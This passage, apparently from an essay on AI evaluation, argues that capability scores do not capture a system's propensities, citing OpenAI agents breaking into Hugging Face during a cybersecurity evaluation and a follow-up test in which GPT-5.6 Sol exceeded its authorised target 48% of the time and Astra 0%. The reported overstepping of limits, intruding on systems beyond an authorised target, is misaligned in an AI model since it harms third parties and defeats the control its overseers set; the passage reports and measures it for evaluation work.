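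Neither overall scores nor domain thresholds measure what a system tends to do, which Burnell and colleagues call its propensities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI. Astra does better on both ARC-AGI-3 and the cybersecurity measures, so someone who judged risk by ability alone would have expected Astra to go beyond its target more often than Sol in this test.
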